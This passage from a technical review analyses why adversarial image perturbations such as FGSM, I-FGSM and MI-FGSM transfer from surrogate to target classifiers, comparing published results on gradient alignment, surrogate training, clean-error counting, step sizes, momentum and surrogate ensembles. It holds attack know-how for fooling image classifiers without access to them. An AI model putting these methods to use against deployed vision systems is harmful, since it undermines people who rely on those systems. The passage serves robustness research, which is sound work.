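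They also tried a version that resembles FGSM. On all ten digits, they took the sign of the difference between two class averages and multiplied it by 0.3, a very large ε for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. Models that learn the same task tend to use the same obvious differences between the classes, so their gradients share a component that comes from the data. The convolutional network's higher accuracy suggests that this component explains less of the transfer between models that learn more elaborate features.

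In the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many directions fool two models at once. They looked for perpendicular perturbations that each raise the surrogate's loss enough to change its answer. If the loss is linear, k perpendicular directions can all make the same angle with the gradient, and a step along any one of them raises the loss by 1/√k as much as an equally long step along the gradient. An attacker whose limit is five times the length needed along the gradient can therefore use 25 such directions.

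For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, this method found an average of 44.28 working directions per digit on the surrogate, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. Random combinations of the working directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, the method found 15.18 directions on the surrogate, and 2.24 of them also fooled the target.

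The paper's abstract describes the result as a space of about 25 dimensions, but that number depends on the permitted perturbation length as well as the networks. By the paper's formula, doubling that length would quadruple the number of directions on the surrogate. The limit was also generous. A Euclidean length of 5 spread evenly over 784 pixels is about 0.18 per pixel, or 46 on the 0 to 255 scale. Still, the result shows that a perturbation can fool both models without following one exact direction, which helps explain why a step that is wrong at many pixels can work.

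Next, they measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries are. From each test digit, they moved in a straight line in steps of 0.05 until the model's prediction changed, and recorded the distance. They used three directions: towards the nearest digit of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random point that the model assigned to another class. They then compared the distances for two models along the same line. For most pairs, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the digit.

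The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction for a pair of ordinary networks, and the target's boundary differed from it by only 0.32. An attacker who goes somewhat past the surrogate's boundary is therefore likely to cross the target's too. The exception was an SVM surrogate, which gave much larger differences. The suspected cause was the way the software used in the experiment extends an SVM to ten labels.

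A perturbation has to go well past the surrogate's decision boundary to transfer reliably. Another method in the same paper searched for perturbations that only just change the surrogate's answer, within the region where the network is exactly linear. It found them for 93% of digits, but only 17% of these fooled the target, compared with 95% for a full-length step along the gradient. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change are therefore poorly suited to transfer, while FGSM always uses the full ε.

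Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a case where transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to separate 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels near the centre of every image so that the pair had opposite signs in 3s and equal signs in 7s. A quadratic model can classify these images perfectly by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear model can't use them because neither pixel is informative alone. After retraining, both models were still easy to fool. An ordinary gradient step fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic model, but neither attack transferred to the other model.

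This shows that attacks don't always transfer between two models, even when both are accurate and vulnerable. But the dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves this way.

### What alignment at the original image leaves out

The formula for the transferred gain uses the target's gradient at the original image, but the exact rise in the target's loss is ε · ḡₜ·sign(gₛ), where ḡₜ is the target's average gradient along the line from the original image to the altered one. Two surrogates can match the target equally well at the original image and differ further along that line. Iterative attacks also depend on the surrogate's curvature, because they use its gradient at several points.

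Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, found that alignment and transfer do not always change together during training. They trained five network designs on CIFAR-10 for 90 passes through the data and attacked with copies saved throughout training. Partly trained surrogates worked better than fully trained ones for every attack they tried, including FGSM. I-FGSM attacks from a fully trained ResNet-18, for example, reduced a GoogLeNet target's accuracy to 35.4%, while those from the best partly trained ResNet-18 reduced it to 5.6%.

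For the ResNet-18, the copies from roughly the 20th to the 40th pass transferred best. The cosine similarity between the surrogate's and the target's gradients jumped after the 30th pass, when transfer also improved. In many cases, the similarity then stayed high while transfer got worse. The surrogate's loss became more curved over the same period. A regression of the targets' accuracy on gradient similarity and curvature, adjusted for surrogate design, explained 68% of the variation in accuracy.

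Miller and Vosoughi attributed the effect of curvature to local peaks in the surrogate's loss that trap the attack. This can't explain the FGSM result, because a single step uses only the signs of one gradient from the surrogate. A partly trained network may have a gradient that better matches the target's over the whole length of the step, but Miller and Vosoughi measured gradient similarity only on the original images.

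Zhang and colleagues varied the surrogate's training more widely. They measured gradient similarity as the cosine between the two models' gradients, and smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss around an image. The table gives their results for PGD attacks at ε = 8, transferred from a ResNet-18 to an ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Ranges in the table cover light and heavy versions of a method.

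| Training of the surrogate | Cosine with target | Smoothness | Success on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | Baseline | 71% |
| CutMix (pastes parts of images into others) | 0.036 | Mostly lower | 16–38% |
| Label smoothing (softens the correct labels) | 0.047 | Higher | 45–47% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.139 | Much higher | 93% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.196 | Higher | 94% |

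Neither alignment at the original image nor smoothness fully explains transfer. The penalty on the input gradient raised the success rate by 22 points without improving the cosine, and label smoothing produced a smoother surrogate that transferred much worse. Over all the surrogates in the study, the two measures together explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in success, depending on the dataset, target and ε. As ε grew, success correlated less with the cosine (from 0.86–0.92 at ε = 4 to 0.59–0.82 at ε = 16 on CIFAR-10) and more with smoothness. This would be expected if a gradient measured at the original image is a worse guide further away. But all these results are for PGD, and part of the benefit of smoothness may come from its extra steps.

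Attacks transfer better from a surrogate adversarially trained on slightly altered images than from an ordinary one, but this advantage disappears when the training images are strongly altered. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training keeps making the surrogate smoother, with diminishing returns, and keeps lowering its gradient similarity to ordinary targets. They proposed that similarity falls because the surrogate has in effect learned from different data.

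Their results on data augmentation, which alters the training images or labels, fit this idea. A surrogate trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images, had a cosine of 0.035 with an ordinary target, but 0.160 with a target also trained with Mixup.

This qualifies the advice of Demontis and colleagues to prefer strongly regularised surrogates. Regularisation helps as long as the surrogate still learns roughly what the target learned. Which method gives the best balance also depends on the dataset. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low after small changes, beat the input-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10 but lost to it in 11 of 12 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

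Adversarially training the surrogate can either raise or lower transfer. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) attacked four ordinary ImageNet classifiers at ε = 16 with a ten-step momentum attack. Attacks crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 44.0% of the time on average, compared with 76.0% for those crafted on an adversarially trained surrogate. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the order reversed: an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 83.9%, while two adversarially trained surrogates reached only 29.1% and 24.9%. The CIFAR-10 surrogates may have been too robust to transfer well. When Jiang and Chen varied the strength of adversarial training in a controlled test, transfer again peaked at a low strength.

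*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports no clear relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transfer. The study ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstood AutoAttack and used one model drawn at random from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlations between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the paper concludes that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor. However, the test could easily have missed a relation. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a relation that rises and then falls can produce a linear correlation near zero.

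An attacker still can't calculate in advance how a particular image will affect the target, because gₜ is unknown. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Katzir and Elovici that it is nearly impossible to predict whether a specific adversarial example will fool an unseen model. Choosing a good surrogate is more realistic. In Miller and Vosoughi's experiments, the best training stage for a given surrogate was the same for every target under all attacks but one, so an attacker could find it by testing on models other than the target.

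Which models count as similar can also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares attacks transferred between systems that detect faked images. Sharing a backbone, the main network that extracts features, mattered most under one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more under another. The paper does not measure gradients, but it concludes, as the formula also implies, that a low success rate on a target may mean only that the surrogate was a poor match, not that the target is robust.

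## How large the gap is at a fixed perturbation size

In three ImageNet studies with ε fixed at 16, FGSM's success rate against other networks with ordinary training ranged from about a quarter of its white-box rate to slightly above it. Both extremes come from the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to alter 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. They tested the altered images on the ResNet-50 and on seven other networks with ordinary training. Three of the seven are also convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns into larger ones, and four are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare patches from anywhere in it.

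| Tested network | Type | FGSM success | Share of white-box success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Convolutional | 49.2% | – |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 54.6% | 111% |
| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 48.2% | 98% |
| Inception v3 | Convolutional | 32.8% | 67% |
| Swin | Transformer | 19.4% | 39% |
| Visformer | Transformer | 18.7% | 38% |
| PiT | Transformer | 14.1% | 29% |
| ViT | Transformer | 11.9% | 24% |

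FGSM used the ResNet-50's gradient but fooled that network on only about half the images, while an iterative attack with the same ε fooled it on 99.6%. FGSM's average success rate on the other networks was 28.5%, with 45% on the convolutional networks and 16% on the transformers.

With 1,000 images, the one-point difference between MobileNet-v2 and the surrogate could easily be due to chance. VGG-16's 5.4-point lead is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

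### How a transferred attack can score above the white-box one

To first order, an FGSM step computed on a surrogate can't raise the target's loss more than a step of the same size computed from the target's own gradient. The transferred step can still fool the target more often than it fools the surrogate if the surrogate is much harder to fool.

Suppose FGSM raises ResNet-50's loss on an image by 0.9, but the margin is 1.0, so the attack fails. A step from VGG-16's own gradient would raise VGG-16's loss by 2.0, and the transferred step has 20% of that effect. It therefore raises the loss by 0.4, which exceeds VGG-16's margin of 0.3 and changes the answer.

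Curvature may add to the difference. FGSM can overshoot on the surrogate, while the target's loss may stay closer to linear along a step that only partly follows its gradient. Wang and colleagues did not measure curvature or run FGSM on VGG-16 with access to the model, so their results can't separate this effect from a difference in margins.

An earlier round of the benchmark shows how much the comparison depends on how easily the surrogate itself is fooled. *TransferAttack* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the software library behind the benchmark, used ResNet-18 as the surrogate. FGSM fooled ResNet-18 96.1% of the time, almost twice the later figure for ResNet-50, but it fooled ViT only 15.0% of the time. The attack therefore kept 16% of its success rate on ViT, compared with 24% in the later round, even though it fooled ViT slightly more often in the earlier one. The two rounds used different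 images, and other settings, including ε, may have differed too.

The ResNet-50 may have held up better because of how it was trained. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer published ResNet weights, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. If they used those weights, their white-box figure comes from an unusually robust surrogate.

The large difference between convolutional networks and transformers is probably due partly to FGSM transferring better between similar designs, but some targets are also easier to fool whatever the surrogate. Wang and colleagues tested ten multi-step attacks made on transformers, and all ten fooled VGG-16 more often than PiT, which is a transformer. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same family, 33.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the transformer Swin and 60.2% for a DenseNet,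 a convolutional network from another family.

### Two earlier studies with Inception networks

Kurakin and colleagues tested models that were much more alike in 2016. They trained two copies of Inception v3 from different random starting weights, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. A year later, Dong and colleagues compared Inception v3 with Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. The first two rows of the table below give the results with Inception v3 as the surrogate, and the last gives the 2026 results for comparison.

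| Study | White-box success | Success on other networks | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 65% | 45–53% | 69–82% |
| Dong and colleagues | 72.3% | 25.3–28.2% | 35–39% |
| Wang and colleagues | 49.2% | 11.9–54.6% | 24–111% |

The first two rows do not depend much on the choice of surrogate. Across all twelve pairs of different networks, FGSM kept 69 to 82% of its white-box success in the 2016 study and 35 to 59% in the 2017 study.

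In the 2016 results, attacks transferred slightly better between networks of the same design. Attacks on the two standard copies of Inception v3 succeeded 52 to 55% of the time when they came from another Inception v3, and 47 to 51% of the time from Inception v4. The 2017 results don't show this effect. Inception v4 misclassified 28.1 or 28.2% of the images whichever of the other three networks supplied the gradient. On Inception v3, attacks from ResNet-152 did slightly better (35.0%) than attacks from the two networks with Inception in their names (32.7% and 32.6%).

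Dong and colleagues also ran FGSM on each of the four networks with access, so their results can be used to compare gradient sources on the same target. FGSM fooled Inception v4 61.0% of the time with its own gradient and 28% with another network's, so the transferred attack succeeded 46% as often. That ratio was 45 to 50% on the other two Inception designs and 35 to 37% on ResNet-152. Because each comparison uses the same target, differences in how easily the networks are fooled cannot explain these losses. They are the clearest evidence at this ε that FGSM weakens sharply when it uses another model's gradient.

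### What clean errors do to the gap

The two older studies also counted success differently. Kurakin and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random, including some that the networks misclassify without any attack. Dong and colleagues used only images that all their networks classified correctly, because they considered success rates less meaningful otherwise. According to *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), researchers usually assume, as Dong and colleagues did, that an attack should turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

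Let c be a network's clean error, the share of unaltered images it misclassifies, and let s be the attack's success on the images it classifies correctly. If the images that were already wrong stay wrong, the error after the attack is

m = c + (1 − c)s

and the success on correctly classified images is

s = (m − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose FGSM succeeds on 70% of the images that the surrogate classifies correctly and on 32% of those that the target classifies correctly. If both networks have a clean error of 20%, their raw errors under attack, which include the images they misclassified before it, are 76% and 45.6%. Measured by raw error, the gap is about 30 points instead of 38, and the share retained is 60% instead of 46%, although the attack is the same. When both networks have the same clean error c, using raw error multiplies the gap by 1 − c.

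Kurakin and colleagues give a clean error of 21.6% for Inception v3. Correcting for this error lowers FGSM's white-box success from 65% to 55% and its success on the second copy from 52% to 39%. The share of white-box success that transfers therefore drops from 80% to 70%.

The correction has a larger effect on the one pair that appears in both studies, Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the target. The transferred attack succeeded 45% of the time in the 2016 study and 28.2% in the 2017 study. If Inception v4's clean error was about 20%, the corrected 2016 figure is 31%, so the counting rule explains most of the disagreement. The rest could arise because Dong and colleagues used only images that every network classified correctly, which tend to be easy ones with wide margins.

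The white-box figures differ more, however. The corrected 2016 figure for Inception v3 is 55%, while Dong and colleagues found 72.3%, despite using images that were easier to classify. Differences in the trained copies or image preparation may explain the gap. On this pair, FGSM kept about 56% of its white-box success in the corrected 2016 results and 39% in the 2017 results, mainly because the surrogates differed in how easily FGSM fooled them.

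Kurakin and colleagues also reported transfer rates. Of the images that the first Inception v3 classified correctly before FGSM altered them and misclassified afterward, 56% also fooled the second copy. This selection excludes images that the first model misclassified even without alteration, but it does not exclude those that only the second model did.

The 56% transfer rate implies that fewer than half of the second copy's errors were transfers in this strict sense. Out of 1,000 images, the first network misclassified 650 under attack. It had misclassified about 216 of those without an attack, so FGSM caused about 434 of the errors. If 56% of those 434 images also fooled the second copy, they account for about 243 of its 520 errors. The other 277 were images that the first network had misclassified without an attack, or images on which FGSM had failed to fool it.

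A stricter definition of an error makes the gap wider. Kurakin and colleagues also counted top-5 errors, which occur when the correct label is missing from a network's five most probable answers. By this measure, FGSM's success rate was 46% on the first Inception v3 and 22 to 28% on the other three networks, so it kept 48 to 61% of its success when transferred. Clean errors add little to these figures, because the network's top-5 error on clean images is only 6%. A weakened step is also less likely to push the correct label behind at least five others.

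### Clean errors in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues define a benign sample as one that a network can classify correctly, but their success formula counts every altered image that is misclassified. They do not report any target network's error rate on unaltered images.

The lowest success rate that any attack had on a target gives a rough ceiling on that target's clean error, because an attack that pushes away from the correct label rarely corrects a mistake. By that reasoning, clean error was at most about 36% for VGG-16, 34% for MobileNet-v2, 25% for ResNet-50, 18% for Inception v3 and 8% for ViT, though the true figures could be far lower.

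These upper bounds are too loose to show whether FGSM did better on VGG-16 than on the surrogate, ResNet-50. Its success rate on correctly classified images could be from 29 to 55% on VGG-16 and from 33 to 49% on ResNet-50. On ViT, FGSM may have added as little as 4.4 points to the clean error, which would put the share retained below the 24% in the table.

In the same benchmark, FGSM scored 40.0% on an adversarially trained network, higher than on the undefended Inception v3. The network's errors on clean images probably explain this. Nearly every other weak attack also scored between 38 and 41% on it. Across all the gradient-based attacks, success ranged from 7.5 to 68.4% on ViT but only from 39.7 to 49.7% on the adversarially trained network. If that network misclassified about 38% of the images before any perturbation, most attacks would have had to raise its error rate by only a point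 or two to produce this pattern.

Targeted attacks help separate an attack's effect from a network's ordinary mistakes, because a network choosing among 1,000 labels almost never picks the attacker's label by accident. One of the strongest, Learn to Transform, produced the chosen label 88.6% of the time on MobileNet-v2, 41.5% on ViT and 0.2% on the adversarially trained network. The untargeted version had a 48.6% success rate on that last network. This suggests that the perturbations had little control over its answers, and that most of the 48.6% were mistakes it would have made anyway.

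The choice of images also seems to affect the scores. In its earlier round, *TransferAttack* used images that all or most of its models classify correctly. Weak attacks scored around 30% on the adversarially trained network in that round, compared with around 40% in the later one, and FGSM scored 33.4%. The surrogate was also different, but a weaker attack probably doesn't explain the lower scores, since FGSM did slightly better on ViT in the earlier round.

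Two of the strongest transfer attacks in the 2026 benchmark exceeded 40% against the adversarially trained network, reaching 60.9% and 70.8%. One varies the surrogate at random while computing the attack, and the other retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the data more closely. FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50 does neither, and its step probably matches the robust network's gradient poorly.

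Scores cluster in the same way on a target that uses randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of each image. FGSM scored 26.8% on it, and the lowest score of any attack was 26.2%. HGD, a defence that cleans the image before classifying it, shows the opposite pattern. One attack scored only 1.4% there, so HGD's error on clean images must be very low, and most of FGSM's 8.8% must be errors the attack caused. FGSM's raw success rate is about three times as high on the smoothed network as on HGD, but the attack may have caused more new errors on HGD.

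### A medical study with a very small gap

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict almost entirely the claim that FGSM loses strength on transfer. It tested seven attacks on microscope images of tissue, photographs of skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays, using four convolutional networks and three transformers. FGSM succeeded 91.5% of the time with access to the tested network. On transfer, every attack that used a single surrogate succeeded between 80.5 and 81.4% of the time, so FGSM appears to have kept 88 or 89% of its success rate. These figures are averages over networks and datasets, apparently pooled over five values of ε from 2 to 32, so they can't be compared directly with the ImageNet results at ε = 16.

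Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet and did not train them further on the medical images, so the networks had never learned the medical tasks. They counted every wrong answer after an attack as a success and reported no accuracy on unaltered images. The transfer results are close to what random guessing would produce. If the labels are equally common, a network that guesses is wrong 80% of the time on the retinal set, which has five labels, 86% on the skin set, which has seven, and 89% on the tissue set, which has nine. The chest X-ray set has no equally simple chance level because several of its 14 labels can apply to one image.

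Other results in the study also suggest that the networks were guessing. The success rate of transferred attacks hardly changed when ε rose 16-fold. Attacks on transformers succeeded on 100% of the chest X-rays, with or without access to the tested network, which is easier to explain if the networks were already wrong on all of them. Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate is largely independent of perturbation size and image quality, and that researchers should report several measures together. Their advice may be sound, but mistakes the networks make without any attack are a simpler explanation for the lack of a relationship.

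When a network's accuracy is near chance, a transferred step tends to replace one nearly random prediction with another. It corrects some predictions and makes others wrong, so the total error stays near chance for any transferred attack or ε. A white-box step can still raise the error because it pushes away from the correct label on every image. If the clean error was about 80%, white-box FGSM caused errors on more than half of the images that the networks had classified correctly, while the transferred attacks caused few or none on balance. The gap on those images would then be around 50 points, instead of the 10 or 11 reported across all images.

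The attack with the smallest gap in the study combined the gradients of several networks. It succeeded 93.4% of the time in white-box tests and 92.3% on transfer, which Curl and colleagues attribute to the variety of surrogates. However, they say this attack used all the surrogates in a family, and they tested each attack only on networks from the same family. Some of the gradients therefore probably came from the supposedly unknown targets, which would make the 92.3% largely a white-box result.

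## Whether taking more steps helps or harms transfer

Iterative attacks can lose far more strength on transfer than FGSM does. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, plain I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on almost every image but did worse than FGSM on all seven other normally trained networks. The table compares both with two more elaborate iterative attacks. MI-FGSM adds momentum, which carries earlier gradients into each new step. MEF searches for altered images around which the surrogate's loss stays high. All the attacks used ε = 16, and the iterative ones took ten steps.

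| Tested network | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | MEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% | 95.3% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% | 94.1% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% | 91.4% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% | 88.3% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% | 88.7% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% | 80.8% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 68.4% |
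| Average of the seven targets | 28.5% | 19.6% | 34.3% | 86.7% |

The average gap between white-box and transfer success is 80 points for I-FGSM and 21 for FGSM. These gaps aren't directly comparable, because FGSM fools its surrogate only half the time and so has less success to lose. But I-FGSM also did worse on every target, and clean errors can't explain the difference because both attacks started from the same images. Some of FGSM's leads are small, and the 2.4 points on PiT could be chance, but the 18 points on VGG-16 could not.

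Among iterative attacks, success on the surrogate barely predicts transfer. Wang and colleagues tested 26 iterative attacks that differ mainly in how they calculate and combine gradients. All of them fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate at least 95% of the time, but their average success on the seven targets ranged from 19.6% to 86.7%. Twenty-two of the 26 beat FGSM on every target. I-FGSM and a variant called VA-I-FGSM did worse than FGSM on all seven, I-FGS²M did worse on four, and AI-FGTM did worse only on VGG-16.

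The Inception study by Dong and colleagues gave a similar ranking nine years earlier. FGSM beat I-FGSM on ten of the twelve pairs of different networks, and MI-FGSM beat both on all twelve. The question is therefore only why the plainest iterative attack, which is much stronger than FGSM on the surrogate, often transfers worse.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

Kurakin and colleagues suggested in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that the better a method fools the network it attacks, the worse it might transfer. Dong and colleagues developed this idea by comparing an attack to training a model. The altered image corresponds to the model, the surrogate to the training data, and transfer to performance on new data. FGSM underfits because the loss is not linear over a long step, while I-FGSM overfits because it climbs to peaks that may exist only in the surrogate's loss.

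In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran I-FGSM on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks and compared the surrogate's gradient with the target's after every step. The two gradients grew steadily less alike after some initial steps. Li and colleagues call this "probably a major obstacle" to the transfer of multi-step attacks.

In one experiment, two parts of the surrogate's gradient were replaced with the target's to find out where the difference came from. One part records which ReLU units are switched on. The other is p − y, where p is the network's probabilities for the labels and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. Replacing either part improved transfer considerably. The probabilities mattered more in the early steps, and the ReLU units slightly more at the end.

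An example shows the role of the probabilities. Suppose the surrogate and the target both give "cat" 60% for a photograph of a cat. The target gives 30% to "dog" and 10% to "fox", while the surrogate gives 15% to "dog" and 25% to "fox". With the labels in the order cat, dog, fox, p − y is (−0.40, 0.30, 0.10) for the target and (−0.40, 0.15, 0.25) for the surrogate, and the cosine between them is 0.91. A few steps later, the surrogate gives "fox" 98% and the other labels 1% each, so its p − y is (−0.99, 0.01, 0.98). If the target's probabilities have hardly changed, the cosine has dropped to 0.70. The attack now pushes the image mainly towards "fox", although "dog" is the easier mistake to produce on the target. Li and colleagues suspect that each step makes the next one less suitable for the target.

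They address this by calculating each gradient as if the attack had made less progress. At a chosen layer, they shrink the difference between the altered image's features and the original's, then pass the result through the rest of the network. This keeps the surrogate's output less wrong and closer to the target's. The change kept the gradients better aligned, especially after the first 20 steps, and raised success on the targets by 4 points at step 100.

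*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) goes further with a loss function that removes the surrogate's probabilities from this part of the gradient. At every step, the loss pushes the correct label's score down and all the others up equally. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, a VGG-16 target and 1,000 possible labels, the correct label fell to 81st place on average, compared with 41st under the usual cross-entropy loss. But the attack's success rate rose only from 76.4% to 78.5%. The surrogate's drifting probabilities seem to limit how far the correct label falls in the target's ranking more than how often the attack succeeds.

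Declining alignment is also a weaker explanation than it first appears. Even weak agreement with the target's gradient is useful, so later steps should still make some progress on the target, though perhaps much less than on the surrogate. For I-FGSM to finish behind FGSM, its ten small steps must together achieve less on the target than FGSM's one large step.

### Shorter perturbations

One reason is that small steps partly cancel. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, here 16. Ten steps of 1.6 can also move a pixel by 16, but only if the gradient has the same sign at that pixel every time. If the sign is positive eight times and negative twice, the pixel moves by 9.6, and if it is positive and negative five times each, the pixel returns to its original value.

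Most attackers set the step size to ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so a pixel that reverses direction even once can never reach the limit ε. With larger steps or more of them, it can. Suppose ε is 16 and each step moves a pixel up with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, and down otherwise. After ten steps of 1.6, the typical (root-mean-square) change is 10.4, or 65% of FGSM's. After 20 steps of 4, with the usual clipping at 16, it is 14.9, or 93%, because a pixel that has moved back soon reaches the limit again.

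Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested both settings with a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet-style images and ε = 16. I-FGSM transferred better with more steps of a fixed size, until its success levelled off. It also transferred better with larger steps when the number of steps was fixed. Given enough steps, it overtook FGSM. Its success on other networks rose closely with the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and they concluded that I-FGSM transfers poorly because it takes too few steps rather than too many.

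Dong and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with I-FGSM attacks on Inception v3 transferring less well as the number of steps grew from one to ten. The two results are compatible because Dong and colleagues divided a fixed total of 16 among the steps. They started with FGSM, a single step of 16, and each added step made all the steps smaller and gave them more chances to cancel. The other experiment started with one small step that used only a fraction of the limit, so each further step can enlarge the perturbation.

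The number and size of steps may change I-FGSM's results by tens of percentage points. For attacks from a ResNet-50 on a VGG-16 at ε = 16, Wang and colleagues report 36.5% with ten steps of 1.6, while Zhang, Benz and colleagues report 76.4% with 20 steps of 4. On Inception v3, the figures are 17.7% and 34.8%. The trained copies of the networks may differ between the studies, so the step settings may not explain the whole gap. Still, I-FGSM is at a disadvantage when its steps add up to exactly ε, as they do in most published comparisons with FGSM.

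Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation either. If it were, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues point out, I-FGSM could never beat FGSM, whose perturbation is already about as long as the limit allows. When an iterative attack does transfer better, it must have found a better direction, so the extra gradients can contain useful information about the target as well as about the surrogate's peculiarities. The correlation with length also doesn't rule out overfitting. With more steps, the perturbation becomes both longer and more closely fitted to the surrogate, and the rising curve shows only that the gain outweighed any harm. Comparing I-FGSM with an FGSM perturbation shrunk to the same length would separate the two effects.

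A face-recognition study also found no harm from extra steps. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested DiffPrivate, an attack that uses an image generator to alter a face until a recognition system no longer matches it to the same person. They ran it for between 20 and 70 iterations on seven recognition models and divided its success on the other models by its success on the surrogate. Overfitting in longer runs should have lowered this ratio, but it was 0.53 at 20 iterations, between 0.54 and 0.58 from 30 to 60, and 0.61 at 70, where success on the surrogate was also highest. The test used only 216 pairs of photographs, so the small changes mean little. DiffPrivate edits the generator's internal description of the face rather than moving pixels by the sign of a gradient, so the result is evidence about overfitting in general more than about I-FGSM.

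### What momentum changes

Momentum reduces cancellation without larger steps. MI-FGSM, which Dong and his co-authors introduced, keeps a running total g of the gradients so far and takes the sign of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The attack divides each gradient by its L1 norm because gradients at different steps can differ greatly in size. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient the attack keeps at each step. At μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 all past gradients count equally. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked around 1.

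Suppose an attacker takes five steps of 3.2, and the scaled gradient at one pixel is 3, −1, 2, −1 and 1 in turn. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up, down and up, for a net change of 3.2. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4, 3 and 4, all positive, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up five times and reaches the limit of 16. The two reversals might reflect small bumps in the surrogate's loss that the target doesn't share.

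Dong and colleagues confirmed that successive updates point in more similar directions with momentum than without it. They suggested that this could help because a steadier attack is less likely to get trapped on a poor local peak and because it produces a longer perturbation. The two are closely connected, since in the pixel example the same change in the signs makes the attack steadier and the perturbation longer. The extra length could explain MI-FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM, but not its advantage over FGSM, whose perturbation is at least as long. On average, MI-FGSM's direction must therefore suit the target models better than FGSM's.

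The next table gives averages from their experiments at ε = 16, with ten steps for the iterative attacks. The last column is for attacks on three surrogates at once.

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Success on another network, one surrogate | Success on another network, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.4% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| I-FGSM | 99.5% | 24.2% | 57.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.5% | 52.4% | 78.8% |

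I-FGSM and MI-FGSM were equally strong on the surrogate, but MI-FGSM transferred more than twice as often. This is evidence against a general trade-off between strength on the surrogate and transfer. The trade-off applies to FGSM and plain I-FGSM with the usual step size, and it disappears when the attacker combines the gradients differently, as MI-FGSM does.

Later attacks extend the same principle to the area around the path already taken. VMI-FGSM, for instance, adjusts each gradient using the average gradient at nearby points. In the 2026 benchmark, it averaged 54.6% on the seven targets, compared with 34.3% for MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues conclude that averaging over neighbouring points and searching for broad, flat peaks both tend to improve transfer. A narrow peak is more likely to exist in only one network. These attacks need extra gradient calculations at each step.

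### Attacking several surrogates at once

If extra steps overfit to one surrogate's peculiarities, they should become more useful when the attacker uses several surrogates, just as a flexible model benefits from more training data. This does not obviously follow from the length explanation.

Dong and colleagues tested this with their four ordinary ImageNet networks. They attacked three at a time and kept the fourth as the target. To combine the surrogates, they averaged the logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities, and calculated the loss from the averages:

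l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + w₃l₃(x)

where lₖ(x) holds the logits of surrogate k and each weight is 1/3. Averaging the logits worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses. With Inception v3 as the target, for example, I-FGSM succeeded 72.1% of the time with averaged logits and about 63% with either of the others.

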